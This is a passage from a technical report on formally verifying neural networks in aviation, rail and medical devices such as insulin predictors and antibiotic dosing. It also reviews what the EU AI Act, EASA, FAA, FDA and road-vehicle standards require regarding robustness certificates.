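Driverless trains pose verification problems with many inputs and with few. A train that has to detect a person on the track needs cameras or similar sensors, so a proof about its obstacle detector would be difficult for the same reasons as one about runway images. A network that estimates braking distance from speed, load and gradient would be much closer to the aircraft cases with few inputs. The track restricts where a train can go, which simplifies the equations of motion in a closed-loop proof, but it doesn't limit what may appear in front of the camera.

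### What is within reach

The following table compares the cases with published counts:

| System | Inputs that vary | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal collision avoidance, one slice | 3 | DeepPoly, Reluplex, Planet | About 95% agreement with the table, exceptions stored |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 4 | Reluplex | 9.4% of queries refuted |
| ACAS Xu benchmark | 5 | α,β-CROWN | 75% proved, 25% refuted |
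| Airbus stress prediction | 216 | Attack, CROWN, exact solver | About 45% of test points refuted |
| Traffic signs | 2,700–12,000 | α,β-CROWN | None proved, 80% refuted, 20% open |

The properties differ, so the percentages do not show which networks are safer. The queries cover less of the input space further down the table. With three to five inputs, engineers can divide an entire operating range into pieces and check every piece. With 216 inputs, Airbus could settle queries only about small changes around individual test points. With thousands of pixels, even the best verifier can fail to settle a query about small changes around a single image.

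In 2023, Cofer similarly thought that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify for functions up to the highest assurance level, given a full development process and a justification that unintended behaviour is absent. Formal methods are one way to provide that justification. He did not yet expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet the same objectives. The 2026 competition results show much faster tools but no general solution for images.

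He also notes that aviation does not strictly need machine learning for the simple functions, because alternatives exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. These alternatives help to explain why the proofs work there. The ACAS Xu table and the stress simulation each define precisely what the network should output, so a verifier can use them as its specification. Nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like in every kind of weather, so an engineer verifying a vision network has to devise a specification as well as prove that the network meets it.

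None of these studies reports that a regulator approved a system based on a sensitivity certificate. The Airbus networks were prototypes, HCAS and VCAS are simplified research systems, and the FAA-sponsored runway system is hypothetical. ForMuLA's network for ground maintenance came closest to practical use, but the project was a demonstration of methods. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that conventional development processes can accommodate some machine-learning functions, including one that classifies runway signs, up to level C, two levels below the highest.

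## Case studies in medical devices and diagnosis

The engineers in the aircraft studies could often compare a network with a table or a simulation. Doctors rarely have such an exact reference, but they often know whether an output should rise or fall when an input changes. For example, more insulin lowers blood glucose, and a deeper coma raises the risk of death. As in aviation, a verifier can usually check that a network follows such a rule over a wide range of input values only if the network has few inputs.

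### Which way insulin moves the forecast

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose every few minutes, predicts future levels and adjusts an insulin pump. If the predictor had learned that insulin raises glucose, the controller might give more insulin to someone whose glucose was dangerously low.

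Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) looked for this error in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*. Their networks had two layers of eight neurons and predicted glucose an hour ahead from 14 inputs, which were the glucose readings and insulin doses of the last half hour. The training data came from the glucose sensors and insulin pumps of people in a clinical trial, an average of 38 days per person.

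The insulin check compared two copies of a network that received the same inputs, except that one dose was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. The check covered glucose readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the range of the sensor, with changes of at most 25 mg/dL between readings. The dose under test could be up to 5 units. An exact solver then found the largest amount by which the second forecast could exceed the first. If that amount is not positive, the extra insulin never raises the forecast within these limits.

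The ordinary network failed, and so did one that processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. In the worst case, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the glucose forecast by about 25 mg/dL. A third network passed because its training allowed only weights that make insulin lower the forecast or leave it unchanged. All three had almost the same average error, 46 or 47 mg/dL, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the fault.

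Kushner and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the wrong sign for insulin's effect on glucose because of mealtimes. People inject insulin before they eat, so a large dose in the records is often followed by a rise in glucose. The team had removed sequences with a meal between the inputs and the forecast, but they note that meal records are often unreliable.

The problem has not gone away with newer networks. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, trained several kinds on records from 25 people. They then added a 2-unit dose at times when glucose was high and counted how often the forecast fell or stayed level, as it should:

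| Network | Median error 30 minutes ahead (mg/dL) | Typical share of forecasts that fell or stayed level |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, a network for sequences | 15.8 | 11% |
| Transformer | 16.0 | 41% |
| Convolutional network | 16.2 | 71% |
| The same, trained to agree with a physiological equation | 16.2 | 85% |
| LSTM | 17.5 | 1% |

The errors are for periods with complete insulin records. The GRU had the lowest error, but its forecast still moved the wrong way in most cases. These are sampled tests rather than proofs, but they also measure the size of the response, which a sign certificate does not. A network that ignored insulin altogether would have scored 100%, and the extra 2 units lowered the best network's median one-hour forecast by only 3.9 mg/dL.

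### Proofs that hold only on narrow ranges

Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, tried to verify a longer list of physiological rules. Their network took 36 inputs, covering an hour of glucose, insulin and meal data, and had layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons. They trained it on 40 simulated days from each of 20 virtual patients. Its typical error when predicting glucose half an hour ahead was only 3 mg/dL.

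When the researchers allowed each input its full range in the data, every property they checked failed. They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. For instance, they proved that the forecast rises above 200 mg/dL after a meal if every earlier reading was exactly 180 mg/dL. The property failed when they allowed readings from 180 to 183 mg/dL.

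A larger network, with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers, passed some of the tests that the small network had failed, but failed one that the small network had passed. Most proofs were quick, except for the proof of a limit on how fast the larger network's forecast could change. The verifier Marabou easily proved this limit for readings between 130 and 180 mg/dL, but extending the range down to 109 mg/dL made the proof take 16 days.

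Some of the proved properties are also weaker than they look. One test encoded the rule that insulin lowers glucose as a requirement that the forecast stay at or below 230 mg/dL after a large dose if the earlier readings were between 211 and 220. A network that repeated the last reading, whatever the insulin dose, would pass. These tests also used glucose levels for which the network had little data, since Bagheri and colleagues count only 0.14% of their samples as high glucose. They acknowledge that choosing the thresholds requires input from physicians.

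### A dose limit with no end date

Formal proofs about drug delivery predate these networks. *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) takes a controller that switches between preset insulin rates and checks it against a model of the patient's physiology.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) similarly verifies a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network has layers of 128 and 64 neurons and five inputs: the current concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The input region is a box that covers adults aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms and have temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C.

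The property verified with Marabou is that the current concentration plus the highest rise a single new dose can cause does not exceed the limit. If the limit is 20 and the current concentration is 14, the dose may add at most 6 at its peak. By the time of the next dose, the drug from all earlier doses is past its peak and falling, so the same reasoning applies. Sirman and colleagues used the proof checker Rocq to show that the limit therefore holds after any number of doses. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) uses the same dosing problem to show how a proof about a network can fit into a proof about a whole system.

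This avoids the accumulating errors of the closed-loop aircraft studies, but the proof depends heavily on its model of the body. The proof uses a fixed value for the volume in which the drug spreads, because a varying one would have made the property nonlinear. In the simulator, that volume depends on age and weight. The rise in concentration is inversely proportional to the volume, so if a patient's true volume is half the assumed one, the same dose raises the concentration twice as much. The model also assumes that the patient swallows the drug, although the gut absorbs very little vancomycin and doctors give it by drip for severe infections.

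The proof also assumes that the controller knows the concentration exactly. If the measurement is too low, the peak after that dose can exceed the limit by the size of the error. A designer could allow for this by proving that the peak stays below a stricter limit.

The proof sets no minimum dose, so a network that gave every patient almost nothing would also satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated data from 50 patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections, since they built it to demonstrate the method.

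### A sensor error in units of insulin

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a network sets an insulin dose from one glucose reading. A verifier has proved that, for all readings from 40 to 400 mg/dL, the dose changes by at most 0.02 units for each mg/dL. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 15 mg/dL in either direction, its error can change the dose by at most

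0.02 × 15 = 0.3 units.

The effect of 0.3 units of insulin depends on the patient. For an adult whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, it changes glucose by 15 mg/dL. For a small child whose glucose falls by 200 mg/dL per unit, it changes glucose by 60 mg/dL, enough to lower a healthy 110 to a dangerous 50.

The certificate doesn't show that the dose is right. If the patient needs 1 unit and the network gives 4 for the true reading, the certificate guarantees only that the dose will stay between 3.7 and 4.3 despite sensor error. It also doesn't show that the dose is right for a patient who responds to insulin differently from the people in the training data.

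Errors can also add up across doses and across readings. If the sensor reads 15 mg/dL too high for an hour and the system doses every five minutes, the twelve doses could total 3.6 units too much insulin, unless the controller accounts for insulin already given. If the network uses seven readings, each with a slope of up to 0.02 units per mg/dL, and all seven are 15 mg/dL too high, a single dose could be wrong by 2.1 units.

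The figure of 15 has to come from data on the sensor. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an insulin-delivery system and accounts for sensor error in proofs about the system's ordinary software. The proofs include a separate variable for the patient's actual glucose, which the running program never has access to, so they can cover what happens to the patient when the reading is wrong.

### Risk scores and impossible patients

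Hospitals use vital signs and laboratory values to calculate scores that estimate a patient's risk of dying. It is well known whether many of these measurements should raise or lower the risk, but a model can still learn the wrong direction. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) gives an example from a points-based score that uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3, for a patient who does not respond at all, to 15, for one who is fully awake. Without a constraint on the direction, the model rated patients at 3 as less at risk than patients at 6. The developers say this realistically reflected their data but conflicted with medical knowledge, so they required that the predicted risk never increase as the Glasgow value rises.

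Guaranteeing that an input always moves a neural network's output in the right direction takes either a proof or a restriction on the network's weights, like the one in the third glucose network. Two methods avoid the restriction. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) increases the penalty on slopes with the wrong sign during training until a verifier can prove that none remain. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), which names medicine as an application, corrects the network's output whenever the verifier finds a violation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking the direction of an effect over all inputs is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, so existing verifiers can do it but may be slow on large networks.

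Laboratory values raise a further difficulty because many combinations cannot occur. Laboratories report bilirubin, a waste product from old red blood cells, as a total and as the "direct" part of that total. If both values range from 0 to 10 mg/dL in a box, direct bilirubin exceeds the total in half of the box. The rule that direct bilirubin cannot exceed the total is a linear inequality, so a verifier can add it to the region by the methods described earlier. Looser relationships, such as the one between kidney function and potassium, are harder to write down.

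A proof over the whole box still covers every real patient inside it, but a counterexample is harder to interpret because it may describe a patient who could not exist. In the first counterexample Kushner and colleagues found, glucose went from 176 to 151, back to 176, and then down to 77 in four steps, almost always changing by the maximum of 25 mg/dL. They conceded that real patients seldom show such a pattern.

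They therefore repeated the analysis with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial and varied only the insulin. The worst cases were almost the same, so the fault also occurs with real glucose histories. In one of them, glucose fell to 43 mg/dL, a level at which extra insulin could be fatal, and adding 0.1 units of insulin raised the glucose forecast from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

Limits meant to exclude impossible inputs can also exclude real readings. The last step in that history was a drop of 29 mg/dL, from 72 to 43, which the original limit of 25 would have excluded. The drop may have been a sensor fault, but a working device receives faulty readings too. If a network fails only on impossible inputs, the device needs a check that catches them before they reach the network.

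### Heart rhythms

An electrocardiogram samples the heart's voltage many times a second, and a network that classifies heartbeats takes a series of these samples as input. *VNN* (2023) modifies trained networks to make them easier to verify, and its test data include the MIT-BIH heart-rhythm recordings. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, the modification raised the share of images verified from 22.5% to 75.5% at one size of input change.

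The heart-rhythm tests allowed every sample to change by up to 0.2, while the brain-activity tests allowed changes of up to 0.01. The developers say they chose these limits according to how robust the networks were, so the limits did not come from clinicians or measurements of electrode noise.

That affects what a certificate would mean. If the 0.2 were in millivolts, for example, the region around a normal heartbeat could include traces with no P wave, the small bump that shows the upper chambers contracting. The P wave is usually less than 0.25 millivolts high. Doctors use its absence to recognise some rhythm disorders, so a network that gave every trace in the region the same label would sometimes be wrong. Yet the region would exclude a harmless drift of 0.5 millivolts in the whole trace, which can happen when the patient breathes or moves. A verifier could treat the drift as a single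 input, as it does with the angle of a rotated image.

### Scans

The review *Model-Based and Data-Driven Strategies in Medical Image Computing* (2019) called formal verification "much more challenging" for neural networks than for traditional models. Much of the later work on medical images measures robustness instead of proving it.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses MedMNIST, a public collection of medical images, to estimate how likely a network is to keep its answer under randomly chosen realistic corruptions. It argues that this is more practical than worst-case robustness for judging diagnostic systems. As with the sampled bounds described earlier, the estimate's relevance depends on how closely the simulated corruptions resemble those in the clinic. The probability can also hide a small group of patients for whom the network nearly always fails.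 MedMNIST would also be a natural place to try proofs, because its standard version shrinks images to 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits that verifiers handle well.

Segmentation is harder to verify because the network labels every pixel, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue. A scan of 256 × 256 pixels therefore has 65,536 labels to verify. In 2021, researchers verified segmentation networks using NNV, a tool that passes whole sets of images through a network. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) took a probabilistic approach to such networks.

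Another option is to check each result as it is produced. *Trust, but Verify* (2023) describes a method that hides parts of a scan and has a second network predict them from the segmentation. If the predictions don't match the scan, the segmentation is probably bad. This check proves nothing in advance, but it applies to the patient's own scan, which may differ greatly from any image a verifier has examined.

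### When the scanner or the patient changes

Certificates for small changes would be more valuable if small changes caused most failures in practice. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) instead names robustness and generalisation to new settings as obstacles to clinical use. It simulates the artefacts typical of each kind of image, across 12 datasets and nine imaging methods, and reports that training on them makes classifiers considerably more robust. This is indirect evidence about hospitals, because the artefacts are simulated rather than produced by a new scanner, but it shows how much realistic changes differ from those that verifiers usually cover.

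If a new scanner makes every pixel 5% brighter, a pixel with a value of 200 rises by 10 steps out of 255. Even for changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, the photograph classifiers trained for certification passed verification on only about a third of their images. A verifier could treat a change in brightness alone as a single input. But a move to another hospital may also change the resolution, the image-processing software and the way staff position patients, and nobody has a formula for the combined effect.

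A network can make errors on a new group of patients even when their inputs stay inside the certified region. Bagheri and colleagues note that their simulated patients included no elderly people and nobody heavier than 118 kilograms. Their network does not take age or weight as an input, so an 80-year-old's glucose readings may lie well inside the region. The certificate still holds for this patient, but it doesn't show that the forecast is accurate.

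The same can happen to one person over time. *Staying Alive* (2025) simulates a patient with type 2 diabetes. A network learns from five years of the patient's data, and then the patient's sensitivity to insulin falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over a year, so the same dose has a weaker effect. A network with fixed weights cannot be accurate for the patient both before and after this change, but every certificate for it stays valid.

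Small-perturbation certificates therefore give little assurance about how a network will behave when the scanner, hospital or patient changes. The sign checks on glucose networks were more useful because they covered a wide range of inputs and found a dangerous error on real patients' data.

None of these studies names an authorised device that relied on a verified sensitivity bound, although a manufacturer could have used one without publishing it. In 2026 Sirman and colleagues wrote that the use of neural network controllers in safety-critical healthcare "remains largely unverified". Bagheri and colleagues listed four artificial pancreas systems on the market in 2022. One of them, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicted glucose with simple linear regression. The prediction's sensitivity to each input is that input's coefficient, which can be read from the formula without a verifier.

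## What regulators and standards ask for

None of the laws, guidance documents and standards covered here requires a manufacturer to prove a sensitivity bound for a neural network. Most ask for evidence that a system tolerates errors and disturbances, and let the manufacturer choose the method. Proving a bound is therefore voluntary, and worth doing only if it helps to meet a requirement or replaces other work, such as tests.

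Laws, regulatory guidance and technical standards differ in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope. A regulator's guidance describes one way to comply, and manufacturers may usually propose another. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. However, a regulator can accept a standard as a means of compliance, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow it.

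### Robustness in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), a binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article sets no numerical limits and does not mention formal proof. It lists redundancy, such as a backup system, as a way to achieve robustness, so a manufacturer might comply without showing that the network itself is insensitive to small changes.

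A certificate is most relevant to the Act's paragraph on cybersecurity, which covers inputs designed to make a model make a mistake. A certificate can rule out such inputs within its region, but the Act also accepts measures that detect or respond to an attack.

AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess that product. European medical device rules require this assessment for most software that diagnoses patients or sets doses.

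The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, road vehicles or trains. They already need approval under detailed laws of their own, and a second approval procedure could conflict with the first. The Act therefore amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way.

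Manufacturers will look to a harmonised standard for the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC numbered the draft standard on accuracy and robustness prEN 18229-2. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement, and the late standards were a main reason for postponing. Without a harmonised standard, a manufacturer has to argue directly from the text of Article 15 that its product complies, and can offer a certificate as part of that argument.

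### What EASA expects of an aircraft network

EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has published much more specific expectations. The second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. The paper is guidance, but EASA can make the objectives in it binding for a particular project through special conditions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA has already done this for the first applications from several manufacturers.

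Four of the objectives concern stability or robustness:

- LM-02 requires applicants to choose metrics for stability and robustness and set acceptable levels. The size of the disturbance must be representative of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is intended to operate.
- LM-11 requires an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, for example whether replacing some training data would produce a very different network.
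- LM-12 requires applicants to verify the trained network's stability under ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operational design domain.
- LM-13 requires applicants to verify its robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera, and against inputs chosen to mislead it.

Under LM-02, an aircraft manufacturer could not choose the size of the input change according to how robust its network is, as was done in the heart-rhythm tests in the previous section. It would have to start from the real disturbance, such as the sensor's measured error, and then find out whether the verifier can prove anything about a region of that size.

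EASA calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance with LM-13, but adds that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. It also suggests a use that involves no proof, in which an exact solver searches for inputs that mislead the network and developers add these to the training data.

LM-12 requires coverage of the whole domain, so certificates for neighbourhoods of test points are not enough on their own. As a means of compliance, it suggests a set of verification cases that includes normal conditions, edge cases and corner cases, and it does not demand a proof over the whole domain. For a network with only a few inputs, a manufacturer could go further and certify the whole domain piece by piece.

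Another objective, LM-04, asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are easy to confuse with sensitivity bounds. A generalisation bound limits the gap between a network's average error on its training data and its expected error in operation. One formula in the concept paper bounds this gap by

√((d·log(2N/d) + log(1/δ))/N),

where N is the number of training examples, d measures how flexible the family of networks is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.23, so a network that errs on 2% of its training data might err on 25% of new data. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. A sensitivity bound cannot fill this gap, because a network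 can be stable and wrong.

### From guidance to European rules

EASA is now turning the 2024 concept paper into regulations. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts: a general framework that responds to the AI Act, means of compliance and guidance for that framework, and two sets of changes to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out on 10 November 2025 for consultation and is not yet binding. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the section of the AI Act containing Article 15. In comments quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework includes processes for verifying performance and robustness and initially limits how critical an AI system may be.

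A second proposal is to connect this general framework to the existing aviation regulations. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, EASA (2026) presented aviation authorities with a list of recent work that included only the first proposal.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026).

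*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German aerospace research centre DLR, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. Engineers therefore have no regulatory guidance on which verifier to use, and a manufacturer who wants credit for a certificate has to agree on it with EASA case by case.

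### Sensitivity as the FAA defines it

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started with individual projects rather than a general framework. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy and sets no detailed certification requirements. Applicants follow the existing rules as far as possible and agree with the FAA on how to handle anything new in an issue paper, which records the means of compliance for that project.

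Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function has design assurance level D, the second lowest of five. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved the resulting issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the evidence.

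The FAA has come closer than any other regulator discussed here to asking for a sensitivity bound. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity and completeness of the data. It defines sensitivity as "the change in the output with respect to an input perturbation". Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for these characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them.

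A sensitivity bound fits this definition almost exactly. For example, an applicant could require the recommended altitude to change by at most 100 feet when the measured wind changes by one knot, and prove that the network meets this requirement. But the definition does not require a worst-case bound, so the FAA could also accept a sampled estimate. A certificate does not help establish expected error or level of confidence, because these are statistical quantities.

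### The joint aviation standard

The FAA and EASA usually accept the same technical standards so that manufacturers don't have to prove everything twice. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing one for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

The standard has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. An earlier ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second ballot was due in March 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

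The first issue will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not change in operation. It will go no higher than level C, the middle of the five levels. EASA has likewise announced that it will initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B.

These limits exclude some of the networks that verifiers handle best. The collision-avoidance system TCAS II has level B software, so a neural network that took over its task would probably be out of scope even with complete proofs. The networks that can get approval now would have less serious effects if they failed, and tests may be enough for them.

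The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of evaluating the finished model. This objection may favour certificates, which are evidence about the finished model regardless of how it was developed.

### When proof may replace tests

Aviation already has rules for using proofs about ordinary software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, relies heavily on reviews and tests. Its supplement DO-333 lets applicants use formal analysis to meet some of the same objectives, and both the FAA and EASA accept it. Both documents date from 2011. Before then, Airbus had used program proofs on A380 software in place of some unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time.

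DO-333 sets conditions for this credit. The analysis must be sound, as this report uses the term, and applicants must justify every assumption. If they analyse the source code, they must also show that the property still holds for the program the aircraft's computer will run. They must still run some tests on that computer, because a proof about code cannot establish that the hardware behaves as assumed.

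These conditions would also cover the rounding errors described earlier. Under the logic of DO-333, a proof in exact arithmetic would earn no credit until someone showed that it also holds for the program as it runs.

DO-333 also addresses how much of the program the evidence covers. Testers of ordinary software measure which parts of the code their tests have run. Applicants who replace those tests with proofs must instead show that they have fully verified every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts. Measuring which code has run is almost useless for neural networks, and a complete set of requirements would be far more informative. As the aircraft case studies showed, a network that reproduces a table can have such a set, but nobody has one for a network that recognises runways.

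DO-333 is a supplement for conventional software, but engineers can apply it to the code that runs a network, for instance to prove that the program multiplies and adds the weights correctly. Whether a proof about the trained network can replace tests in the same way depends on the new standard and on agreements with regulators.

### Qualifying the verifier

Engineers who rely on a verifier's answer without checking it may accept an unsafe network because of a bug in the verifier. Tool qualification means showing that a tool is trustworthy enough for its purpose. DO-178C sets out when a tool needs qualification, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it at one of five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

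The level depends on how engineers use the tool:

| Use of the tool | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and its result also justifies leaving out other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural network verifier never adds anything to the aircraft's software, so the first row does not apply. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's output stays within its limits. If the proof replaces the tests for that property, the third row applies. If engineers also use the proof to justify leaving out code that would have cut off excessive outputs, the second row applies. If the proof only adds evidence and all the tests still go ahead, the verifier needs no qualification.

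Machine learning is currently limited to level C at most, so a verifier would need TQL-5 in either case. TQL-5 requires the user to specify what the tool should do and show that it does so in the environment where they use it. It does not require evidence of how the developer built the tool, so qualifying software from a university is feasible.

The tests could include the competition benchmarks for detecting unsound verifiers. A wrong answer on one of them, such as α,β-CROWN's in 2026, would need an explanation and either a correction or a restriction on the tool's use.

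Checking a tool's output is an alternative to qualifying the tool. If a small independent program checks the verifier's proof log, only that program needs qualification. EASA applied the same principle in 2026 to tools that use AI, which may need no qualification if someone verifies their outputs fully and independently.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices that contain neural networks before they go on sale. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers' submissions include a description of the model, an account of the data, a monitoring plan, and performance results on independent test data and for relevant groups of patients. The FDA also mentions inputs designed to deceive a model as one of several cybersecurity risks. The guidance is not binding and does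 not call for a formal proof.

A manufacturer could include a certificate among the results but should label it carefully, because "sensitivity" in a medical submission normally means the share of ill patients whom a test correctly identifies. A network with 99% sensitivity in that sense can still change its classification when one pixel changes.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017) is binding. It requires that software be repeatable and reliable and perform as intended, and that manufacturers develop and verify it according to the state of the art. It does not mention neural networks or prescribe formal methods. In June 2025, the EU's groups for medical devices and AI published non-binding joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the device rules and the AI Act apply together.

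The requirement to reflect the "state of the art" could eventually matter more than any explicit mention of proof. If certificates became routine for small dosing networks, an assessor could reasonably ask why a manufacturer had not computed one. The case studies in the previous section are research prototypes, so routine use is still some way off.

### After the network changes

A certificate is a proof about one function. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the function, so the old certificate does not automatically apply to the new network.

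Suppose retraining changes a single weight in the small network from 1 to 1.1:

y = ReLU(1.1·x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

At (1, 0) the output is now 2.1, so the proven maximum of 2 is false for the new network.

An old bound can sometimes be updated without a full recomputation. The input to the first neuron has changed by 0.1·x1, which is at most 0.1 in size on the box, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference. The new output is therefore within 0.1 of the old one everywhere on the box, so it is at most 2.1. In general, if the old output is at most u and the networks differ by at most d throughout the region, the new output is at most u + d. But retraining usually changes every weight, and the differences can grow from layer to layer, so rerunning the verifier will often give a much tighter bound.

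This shortcut does not work for derivative bounds. Adding 0.001·sin(1000·x1) to a network changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 1.

Manufacturers can also prepare for small updates by treating the weights as extra inputs during verification and letting them vary within stated ranges. If the changed weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, the same reasoning proves a maximum of 2.1 for every such network. The certificate then covers any update that stays in the range, but the bound is looser. Where this is impractical, the verifier can at least start from the splits that worked for the old network, since they still cover the whole region.

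Retraining is only one of the changes that can affect a certificate:

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or removing neurons to save memory | It no longer applies. Compute it again or bound the difference. |
| Storing the weights with fewer digits | The same, because the weights have changed. |
| New processor or software library | The proof in exact arithmetic still holds. Check the allowance for rounding again. |
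| Sensor with larger errors | It still holds for the old region. Compute it again for a larger one. |
| New group of patients | It still holds for the old region, but it does not show that the network is accurate for them. |

Aviation guidance reflects most of these distinctions. EASA's concept paper requires applicants to assess how every conversion or optimisation after training affects the network's behaviour. Under the same paper, applicants should also specify how far the installed network's outputs may differ from those of the trained one. If that tolerance is 0.01 and holds throughout the region, a certified maximum of 2 for the trained network becomes 2.01 for the installed one. Comparing the two networks on test inputs would not establish that the tolerance holds throughout the region. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a change of hardware or software platform requires an analysis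 of which assurance objectives the applicant must meet again.

EASA currently rules out networks that keep learning in operation. In comments that Halldale quotes, it expects developers to retrain offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. This suits certificates because the network stays fixed between updates and developers have time to run the verifier before each release.

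US law allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, after which the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. According to the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Under the AI Act, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment likewise do not require a new assessment, because they do not count as a substantial modification.

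A certificate could be one of the acceptance tests in such a plan. For the invented insulin network in the previous section, the plan might allow an update only if a verifier proves again that the dose changes by at most 0.02 units for each mg/dL of glucose. The plan would also have to specify what happens if the verifier runs out of time. One proof about a glucose network took 16 days, which would rule out weekly updates. The plan would still need accuracy tests on patient data.

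### Road vehicles

The standards for road vehicles are voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use them to show that a design is safe. ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software. It recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four safety levels, though less strongly than some other methods. The standard was written for conventional software.

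Many neural network failures occur without any component breaking. For example, a camera and its software can work as designed while the network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such hazards. Engineers following it identify conditions that could trigger unsafe behaviour, test them and search for others that are still unknown. A certificate can show that one kind of disturbance does not trigger a failure anywhere in a defined region of inputs, but the search also has to include conditions that nobody has defined as a region.

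ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Engineers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI, considering properties such as robustness, and assemble the evidence into an assurance argument. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a similar argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Neither document requires formal proof, but both allow a certificate as evidence.

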